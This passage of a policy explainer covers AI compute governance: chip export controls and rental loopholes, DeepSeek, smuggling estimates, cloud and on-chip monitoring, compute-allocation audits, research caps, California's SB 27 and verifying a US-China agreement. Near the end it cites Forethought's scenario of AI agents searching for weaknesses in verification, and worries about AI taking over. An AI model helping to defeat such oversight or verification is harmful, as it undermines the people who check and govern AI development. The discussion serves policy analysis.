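Matching the raw speed of GPT-4's cluster would take about 53,000 H20s, so the limits made large training runs expensive, as intended. The H20 is much better at inference, because a model has to read its parameters from memory for every token it generates, and the H20's memory is about twice as fast as the A100's. When the bureau wrote its 2023 limits, inference was mostly used to serve customers. Reinforcement learning has since made generating text a large part of training too, so a limit on arithmetic alone now restricts training less than it did.

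### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200

Until 2025 the controls mainly covered China, other states under American arms embargoes, and places from which chips might reach them. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have extended them worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to large clusters.

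The rule sorted countries into three groups. About eighteen close allies could import almost freely, and embargoed countries could import almost nothing. Most others would each have had a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 158,000 A100s, enough for six GPT-4 clusters. Approved companies from the allied group could exceed the allowances, but the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security barred them from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

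The rule was the most ambitious attempt so far at what Sastry and colleagues call allocation. It would have let Washington influence where anyone could build a frontier cluster. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the category for model weights. American export law therefore restricts the chips that train a model much more than the finished model.

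Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, which at first amounted to a ban. That summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 for 25% of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

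Allowing H200 sales to China was a large concession, because an H200 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20. A third-party laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer has to screen its customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places. These conditions don't change what the chips can train once they are in a Chinese data centre, and about 7,900 H200s would equal GPT-4's cluster.

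### Renting, and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

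From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the chips were going. Some exporters apparently thought this requirement had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 in which the bureau told them it had not. So Nvidia needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but it could sell them to a Singaporean company, which could put them in Malaysia and rent them to that subsidiary. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that the Singapore firm Megaspeed did this with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

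The new rule took effect on 19 November. It works by restricting the supply of chips to the data centre, and anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on later, has to work through these steps:

1. **Find out who the customers are.** The rule concerns companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is in one. The location of the customer's office or of the data centre makes no difference.
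2. **Add up the compute those customers get.** It is "significant" above 12 million TPP, which is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s.
3. **Include linked sites.** Data centres count together if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.
4. **Check for the exemption.** Recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, do not count.

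A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the total processing performance (TPP) is above the threshold. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another to Chinese-owned companies. Each site is under the threshold, but together they provide about 14.3 million TPP. The operator's suppliers need a licence only if the two sites are linked.

A customer just under the threshold could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, at 40% utilisation. Meta's Prometheus site has a thousand times as much computing power. The threshold therefore allows customers to train capable models but keeps Chinese developers off foreign clusters as large as those used at the frontier. A company might rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. That would help with inference, where copies of a model can run separately, but less with a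 single large training run, because joining the sites could make them count as linked.

The exemption for recommendation systems is harder to police. Chinese internet companies run these systems on a very large scale, and the same chips can train language models. An operator would have to know what its customer was running, which it could not learn by counting chips.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the eventual user is. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bureau thinks these countries carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files regular reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a US licence, while Amazon or Microsoft can build in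 the same country without one. This makes enforcement easier by leaving fewer and better-known owners to watch, but it also adds to the concentration that opponents of controls worry about.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Public comments close on 19 January. The bureau can't easily take back chips it has already allowed to be exported, so it threatens operators who ignore the deadline with "future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two to stay in business, but much less so for one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

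Suppliers and operators have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so some operators may face disputes about business they thought was lawful. Singapore's government said it did not condone evasion and was consulting the companies affected, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

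Enforcement will depend on the Commerce Department, which may not want to do it. The Treasury wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The government has also suspended a separate rule from September 2025 that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

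### DeepSeek

People on both sides of the dispute over export controls cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the United States banned their export to China, at first for trading research. That was 40% of the number that trained GPT-4, and twice what Stability AI had in 2023. After the ban, DeepSeek bought H800s, which could be legally sold to China until October 2023.

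DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. By DeepSeek's account, V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company reported 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on that cluster, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak. That rate is believable because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers, so the run can be explained without assuming a hidden cluster.

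DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by avoiding tensor parallelism, the method that moves the most data between chips, and by setting aside part of each H800's processor to manage communication. The 2022 limit therefore took some computing power away from training and required a lot of engineering, but it did not prevent the run.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers the final training of V3, which took 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's 2023 price would have cost more than $60 million. Bank of America, cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, called the figure misleading because it leaves out research, experiments and data. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research, so the fault lay mostly with people who compared it with American companies' whole budgets. The company later put the cost of the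 extra reinforcement learning for R1 at about $300,000, and acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments on smaller models.

Dario Amodei concluded that the controls were working. In an essay quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at considerably lower cost. He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so the saving was perhaps five- or tenfold, and he thought most of it was to be expected as methods improve everywhere. He described January 2025 as a "crossover point", at which several companies could briefly build good reasoning models because the technique was new and still cheap. He expected access to chips to separate them again once everyone was spending heavily on it.

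Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power, while American companies lose sales.

DeepSeek's chips are weak evidence for either reading. The company bought its A100s before the 2022 export rule and its H800s while that rule allowed them. V3 is therefore good evidence that the rule was badly drawn, but little evidence of what a strict one would do. The old A100s alone could have trained V3 in about a month at 40% utilisation, or two months at 20%. Export controls restrict new purchases, so they were always going to take years to constrain a company with a stockpile like this.

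The claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive is plausible for the techniques it used to work around slow links between chips. It is weaker for efficiency in general, because a company with plenty of chips also benefits from efficiency and can use the savings to train a larger model. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on more hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the chip bans were. He was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the bans' effect.

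Amodei's prediction has held up less well than his analysis. Eighteen months after he wrote, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips would steadily widen the leaders' advantage. His defenders can point out that the controls leaked badly the whole time, but this means the controls that existed did not have the effect he credited them with.

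DeepSeek also released R1's weights for anyone to download. Keeping chips from a company doesn't stop others from using a model whose weights it has already released.

### How much gets through

Nobody outside the trade knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between ten thousand and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would equal about 440,000 A100s, or nearly eighteen GPT-4 clusters. The range is wide enough that we can conclude only roughly that smuggling has probably been large enough to affect a single company's plans but small compared with the American total.

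Megaspeed's purchases show how many chips one intermediary can buy. Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At 2023 prices, that money would buy a few hundred thousand H100s. Many of the chips Megaspeed bought presumably stayed in South-East Asia and served Chinese customers from there, which until November required no smuggling.

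Rhodium Group projects that, under the deal-making policy compared earlier, the American lead over China in compute would peak at seven times in 2027. Strict enforcement, which would cut off smuggling, unregulated renting and H200 sales, would raise the lead to twelve times that year. If the American total is the same in both cases, those three sources would account for about 40% of the compute Chinese firms have under the deal-making policy.

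### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

The case that controls slow China rests on projections of the United States' lead in 2030. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, Rhodium projects a seventeenfold lead under strict enforcement and a fivefold lead under deal-making. If production grows quickly, it projects a fivefold lead under strict enforcement and a threefold lead under deal-making.

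These ratios can be converted to time if we suppose that compute in both countries doubles every seven months, as the computing power of the largest single site has done since 2024. Raising the American lead in 2027 from seven times to twelve times then adds about five months. In 2030, strict enforcement adds about a year if Chinese production stays weak and five months if it grows. National totals may well grow more slowly than the largest sites, which would make these gains longer. Better methods or copying from American models could make them shorter, but even a few months matter because the race is so close.

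One argument against strict controls is that they speed up China's self-reliance in chips. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use Huawei's, whose software and supply are worse. If controls remove that choice, Huawei gets a captive market, money for its next design, and thousands of demanding users who find its faults. The earlier comparison of projections showed that this effect would have to be very strong to cancel the gain from strict controls by 2030. It could still do so later, when China would have a chip industry beyond the reach of American rules.

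Two things weaken this argument. First, a policy of keeping China dependent works only if China is willing to stay dependent. Its government wants domestic chips whatever the United States does, and officials steered companies away from the H20 even while Nvidia was trying to sell it. Second, a lack of demand has not been the main obstacle for Chinese chipmakers. Their factories lack the best lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, both of which the United States and its allies also restrict. In the last quarter of 2025, three years after the first rule, Huawei accounted for only about 3% of the computing power shipped by the five main chip designers. That share could rise quickly if China solves its manufacturing problems, and Rhodium treats domestic production as the most important variable towards 2030.

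Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends largely on when the lead would matter. If AI that builds its own successors arrives within a year or two and gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage, a larger lead in 2027 is worth having even if it results in a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI's effects come gradually, as Huang and others in the industry have argued, long-term competition matters more, and so does the risk of creating a rival supplier.

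Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, which may be worse than either. Since 2022 Washington has banned chips but allowed near-copies of them, banned the H20 and then taken a share of its sales, and made it possible to sell H200s in China ten months before restricting rentals in Malaysia. A Chinese company watching this would conclude that it could not rely on American chips and should help Huawei succeed, but in the meantime it could still have obtained many of the chips it wanted.

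## How the use of existing clusters would be checked and capped

American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and export controls do not limit what they train in the United States on chips they lawfully own. To slow these companies down, or just to check that they report their large training runs, a government would have to know what their clusters are doing. That is hard to tell from outside, because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are being used to train a stronger model or to answer customers' questions. The government could get this information from the cloud company that rents out the chips, from the chips themselves, or from the developer's records.

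### What a cloud company can see

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which puts those companies in a position like that of banks. Governments already require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and refuse some transactions. *Governing Through the Cloud* applies the same idea to computing and proposes four roles for cloud companies.

As securers, compute providers would protect models from theft with guards, access controls and well-maintained networks. Many already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not hackers working for a government. As record keepers, they would record who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a dangerous model to its developer after an accident. As verifiers, they would check that customers are who they claim to be and that their work is what they say it is. For example, they might check a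 customer's claim to have trained several small models rather than one large enough to report. As enforcers, they would refuse chips to a developer that lacked a required permit.

Cloud companies can easily cut off a customer's account, and often do. As of 2024 they couldn't cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which they normally have no access to. How much they can learn without that access depends on the kind of record.

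| Record | Examples | Do cloud companies have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Who is renting, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer can have used |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the work resembles training |
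| Chip measurements | How busy each processor and its memory are | Some do | The same, in more detail |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | No | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

Billing records are the hardest of these for a customer to falsify, and they are useful on their own. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the customer's compute. For 25,000 A100s over 90 days, the limit is

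25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly three times the estimate for GPT-4, because GPT-4's chips ran at only about a third of their peak speed. From the bill alone, a regulator could rule out a run on these chips above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but couldn't tell whether one had passed the EU's 10^25, since the customer might have used the chips for dozens of small jobs. The regulator would also need to add up the bills of any customer who rented from several clouds.

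Measurements of a cluster's activity can help show what it is being used for. In 2024 a frontier training run kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moved data between them in regular patterns and exchanged little with the internet. In interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, six cloud companies said that the industry often collects such measurements already, to improve its services. Researchers have used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs to train programs that distinguish between ten designs of AI model with 95% accuracy. But they had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real data centres are more varied. Even a 5% error rate could produce many false reports to a regulator.

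The growth of reinforcement learning has made training harder to recognise, because a frontier run may look like inference for long stretches. A cloud company could still measure how much compute a customer had used, but would know less about what the compute was used for.

A bigger problem is that the most important developers often train models in data centres they own, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do, so they would be checking themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to internal use, which closes the legal gap but doesn't make the checker independent. Anthropic and OpenAI rent, but from companies that have invested heavily in the relationship and have little reason to report a customer worth billions.

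The scheme also lost its American legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The export rule of November 2026 gives data centres a reason to find out whether a customer is Chinese-owned, but not to ask what an American customer is training.

### Checks built into the chips

If a government can't rely on the owner of a data centre, it could require checks built into the chips. Proposals include location checks, licences and usage records. Location checks are the closest to ready.

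In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software of this kind, according to Reuters, though customers could choose whether to install it.

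Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia, or limit what an American company does with chips in Indiana.

A licence would do much more, because the chip would work only with a valid digital permit, which a regulator would renew every few weeks or months. A company that broke the rules would lose the use of its chips when the permit ran out. Signing and checking permits is ordinary cryptography. Stopping the owner from removing the check is harder, because the owner has the chip and a strong reason to try, so the hardware would have to resist experts with plenty of time. PauseAI wants to put the check in firmware, which would be quicker to introduce but probably easier to remove. Such licences are still only a proposal.

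A chip could keep a signed log of how long it had worked and with how many other chips, which an inspector could read later. A more ambitious method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran without revealing the data. A developer could then prove that a training run had stayed under a threshold without showing anyone the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded in 2024 that customers could not yet do this widely without further technical work. Nvidia's chips have had sealed areas since the H100, but a large training run uses thousands of chips, and an inspector would need a reliable record of the whole run.

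If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a requirement that applied to every new chip from 2027 would cover most of it by 2029, so the chips already in data centres are less of an obstacle than they seem.

The political objections are harder to answer. Location and usage records raise the same privacy problems as any other record of who runs what. Licences are more dangerous, because anyone who stole the regulator's key or disabled the server that issues permits could stop chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Foreign customers also have no guarantee that Washington would cut off only those who broke the rules. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia answered that its chips had none. If American law required a remote way to disable chips, Nvidia could no longer give that answer, and foreign buyers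 would have a good reason to choose Huawei.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, a licence might restrict only how many chips can work together, or require the approval of several countries. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms best able to enforce rules draw the most serious objections. These three checks fit that pattern, and location checks are nearly ready partly because they can do little.

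### Verified compute allocation disclosure

A newer proposal relies on the developer's own records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors check the reports. Two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project worked out the details a week later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe these steps:

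1. **Log every job.** The company keeps a database of everything its chips do, with the type of chip, the hours used, who started the job, and which model or data it involved. For inference, the log also records whether the output later goes into training. It leaves out the text of conversations when a customer's contract forbids the company to keep them.
2. **Sort the jobs by purpose.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI models and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that contribute to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, and those that don't.
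3. **Publish the shares.** The public report gives the percentage of compute that went to each purpose.
4. **Bring in an auditor.** An independent firm checks the report against the company's records.

The proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests a report every two weeks. Each would include an estimate of the error rate, any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects picked at random from those the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. Companies could start by including the reports in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. Dean and Larsen would then like to move them into financial disclosures, where a false statement has more serious consequences.

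Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think the basic checks are not enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have much more to gain from a false report.

Sorting the jobs leaves the most room for honest disagreement. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and they admit that they have no precise definition. They think the exact line hardly matters as long as unrestricted work can't produce large gains in capability. But a strict line would also restrict some safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so under a cap this work would have to compete for compute with attempts to build a stronger model.

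*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), a forerunner of the proposal, would set a minimum share of compute for safety and require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that work. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether the work was really about safety, because a company would be reluctant to spend that compute on discoveries it had to give to its competitors. But anything published that was useful for building stronger models would also be available to developers in China.

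Lifland argues that almost every measure short of switching the chips off needs some version of these disclosures. For example, auditors checking the waiting period Amodei proposes would have to know that none of the company's chips were running the new model for research. The argument seems right for any rule about what a company does internally. A law that mainly requires tests before a public release needs much less disclosure, since everyone can see when a model is released.

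### Capping research instead of training runs

Once outsiders can trust the reported shares of compute, a government can cap one of them. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
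| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The company keeps all its chips running, and most of the compute it takes from research goes to paying customers, so the cap should cost the company less than a shutdown would. It is unclear whether it could find customers for nearly three times as much compute.

The remaining research would still be very large by the standards of 2023. If the company had a site the size of Meta's Prometheus, equivalent to 2.4 million A100s, the computing power it used for research would shrink from about 1.5 million A100s to 460,000, enough for eighteen clusters the size of the one that trained GPT-4.

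The cap applies to research as a whole because, as Lifland explains, researchers would keep finding better methods if only large training runs were delayed. Those methods would build up unused, so the first run after the delay might produce a sudden jump in capability, and China could steal the methods in the meantime. A cap on research compute slows the experiments that produce these methods.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would mean a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress they expect when AI takes over the work of improving AI. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

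For a cap to buy that much time, several things have to be true:

- Compute has to be what holds research back. If researchers and their AI agents can make up for fewer experiments by choosing them better, the delay will be shorter.
- The auditors have to find most of the research that companies hide or misclassify.
- The cap has to cover every company near the frontier. Otherwise one that is not covered could take the lead.
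- Companies must not respond by building much larger clusters than they otherwise would have.
- The cap has to start on time. January 2027 is only weeks away, and no law could take effect by then, so it would have to be voluntary at first.

A rough calculation suggests the estimate is at least reasonable. Going from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. Suppose a company's total compute doubles every seven months, as the computing power of the largest single site has done. Its research compute would then return to its old level after about fifteen months, and would stay about fifteen months behind where it would have been without the cap. Progress also depends on people and ideas, which the cap does not limit, so the delay in capability would probably be shorter.

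The calculation also shows the main weakness of limiting the share of compute used for research: a company can double its research by doubling its clusters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total amount of research compute. That cap would not loosen as companies grew, but it would restrict the largest companies most, and someone would have to keep lowering it as methods improved. Companies would probably agree more easily to a percentage limit, because it treats large and small companies alike.

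The August proposal was much stricter. It suggested reserving perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Even then, it aimed only to gain time, and Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to arrange something more durable, such as MIRI's draft treaty.

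### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose both a research cap and a waiting period. Becker said AI was "just moving too fast", according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the bill's sponsors as the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

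The most detailed analysis, *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), comes from supporters of the bill. They disclose that they advised the Secure AI Project on it but also list many faults in the bill.

The cap and the waiting period would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including compute and staff, in the past twelve months. Every leading laboratory passed 10^25 FLOP long ago, so coverage depends on the spending test. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

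From 1 April 2027, these companies could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now, along with the length of the waiting period, which would run from the last time a company changed a frontier model's weights. During this period, the company could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to significantly improve its training methods.

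The cap would slow research at once, while the waiting period would matter most after AI had taken over most of the research, when a company's newest model would also be its best researcher. Oddly, the waiting period would let customers use a new model for AI research before its developer could. Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups would do this and that their findings would get back to the developer.

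From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

The companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of compute. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of these reports becomes compulsory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins, although news coverage describes the reports as independently verified. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit, and each company could choose its own method of counting operations. The attorney general could seek fines of $1 million a day per violation, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is more, but would have trouble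 finding violations. If even basic audits are not enough to verify a slowdown, a cap without compulsory audits depends almost entirely on the companies' honesty.

Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both measures, and this exemption worries Lifland and colleagues most. Training methods improve quickly, so a new model just under the threshold may be better than the larger but older models that a company could use for research after a waiting period of several months. The company could then do its research with a succession of small, new models and lose very little. If this research didn't count towards the cap either, the cap might not restrict much.

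This is the argument that smaller models will spread anyway, applied within a single company. It is a stronger objection here than to a rule about who can reach the frontier, because these companies have the best methods and the most compute for making small models good. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. That need not burden small developers, because the $1 billion test could still exclude them. But the test currently counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might escape the law altogether unless legislators changed the test too.

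Even without the exemption, the bill may come too late. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers all fall in 2027. The earliest is May, only a month after the cap would begin. They call a delay of a year or so "quite optimistic" for this bill.

The bill has support inside the companies it would restrict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in favour, although one at OpenAI, who posts as Roon, doubts that limits on a share of compute are a good idea. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but says he would not have a year ago because he would have expected the state to implement it badly. The same day, legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and SB 11, which would impose a complete moratorium. The legislature has not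 yet considered any of these bills, and the new session starts in earnest on 4 January.

Slowing only American companies might let China catch up. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues argued that limits at home would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is true for the part of China's progress that depends on American work, but Chinese laboratories also do their own research. Judging by Kimi K3, a one-year delay would probably be longer than the American lead.

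### What an agreement with China would need to verify

An American auditor can go to court if a company refuses to open its records. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to open its records this way, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Any agreement to limit AI development would therefore need checks that work even when a government is helping to hide violations.

Each side would have to know how many chips the other had and where they were. The largest sites are easy to find, but a site with about 10,000 H100s, just too small for satellites to detect reliably, could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months at 40% utilisation. Missing such a site would matter little if the agreement covered only today's largest training runs, since Prometheus has 76 times as much computing power, but it would matter a great deal under limits as low as those in MIRI's draft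 treaty. Sales records could help account for some of the chips that satellites miss, but Huawei's are in China and Google's are in the United States, so each government would depend on the other for them.

The American and Chinese governments would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. Power use and traffic between servers are promising evidence because they reveal something about a job without giving away the model. Signed records from the chips could show more, but each government would have to trust hardware designed by the other's companies. Chinese officials who suspected back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip are unlikely to accept an Nvidia log as proof, and American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei's logs.

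A limit on research would be harder to check than a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors would have to know the purpose of each job. Reviewers within one country could read the logs, but sharing them with a rival would give a foreign government a detailed description of the country's most valuable research. The harshest rule may be the easiest to verify. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for customers, which would leave no research to classify.

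Detection might also have to be very fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers an agreement in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if it cheated. If detection took several days, Forethought worries, the cheater might already have finished an intelligence explosion, or copied its model and methods elsewhere before losing its computers. The cheater might also use millions of AI agents, each as capable as a human expert, to search for weaknesses in the verification system, so Forethought wants AI models everywhere to have guardrails against helping with such searches. The author, who is not a verification expert, thinks it would be very difficult to make verification highly reliable under these conditions.

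By this standard, a report every two weeks is far too slow, because a site like Prometheus could repeat GPT-4's training about seventeen times in that period. But Forethought's fear depends on AI improving itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within days. That could take many months if research still had to wait for large experiments, and reports every two weeks, combined with regular inspections, could then give the other side enough time to respond.

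## Why the same capability needs less compute each year

The limits described so far mostly stay fixed until someone changes them, while developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Even if nobody evades it, a ban on large training runs only delays a dangerous capability, because after enough years of better methods a permitted run will produce it. The government can keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed, but only by restricting owners of fewer and fewer chips. If methods improve quickly, the delay may be too short to justify these restrictions.

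### How long a fixed limit lasts

Three numbers determine the delay in years, t:

t = ln(C0 ÷ Ccap) ÷ ln g

A capability needs an amount of compute C0 today, and that amount falls by a factor of g each year. The capability therefore needs C0 ÷ g after one year, C0 ÷ g² after two years, and so on until it needs no more than Ccap, the amount a developer is permitted to use.

MIRI's draft treaty would leave sites of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running for a year at half their 16-bit peak, those chips perform

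16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 31,536,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The treaty would require permission for a run of that size, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 85 times as much as that run. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, it will be about four years before the 16 chips can train a model that matches GPT-4. If g is 10, it will be about two years. For the largest runs of 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the delay is about seven years if g is 3 and a little over three if g is 10.

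GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even at the slower rate 16 H100s should be enough to match it by spring 2027.

By the same formula, lowering the limit tenfold delays the capability by only one more year if g is 10 and about two if g is 3. Slowing research is more effective, since cutting g from 10 to 3 roughly doubles every delay. If methods stopped improving, g would be 1 and the capability would never come within the limit. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason.

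### How researchers measure the rate

The ideal experiment would train larger and larger models with an earlier year's methods until one matched a modern model, but this would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers instead collect data on existing models with known scores, release dates and training compute. Some choose a score and track the least compute any model needed to reach it over time. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once.

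For a long time the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result halved about every 8.4 months, making g about 2.7. Its data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for its range of roughly 2 to 6.

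Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers put many models on a single scale of capability. They estimated how much capability rises with compute within families of similar models, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate of g is 6. The calculation depends heavily on 12 models from Meta's Llama families, which is one reason their range runs from 1 to 50.

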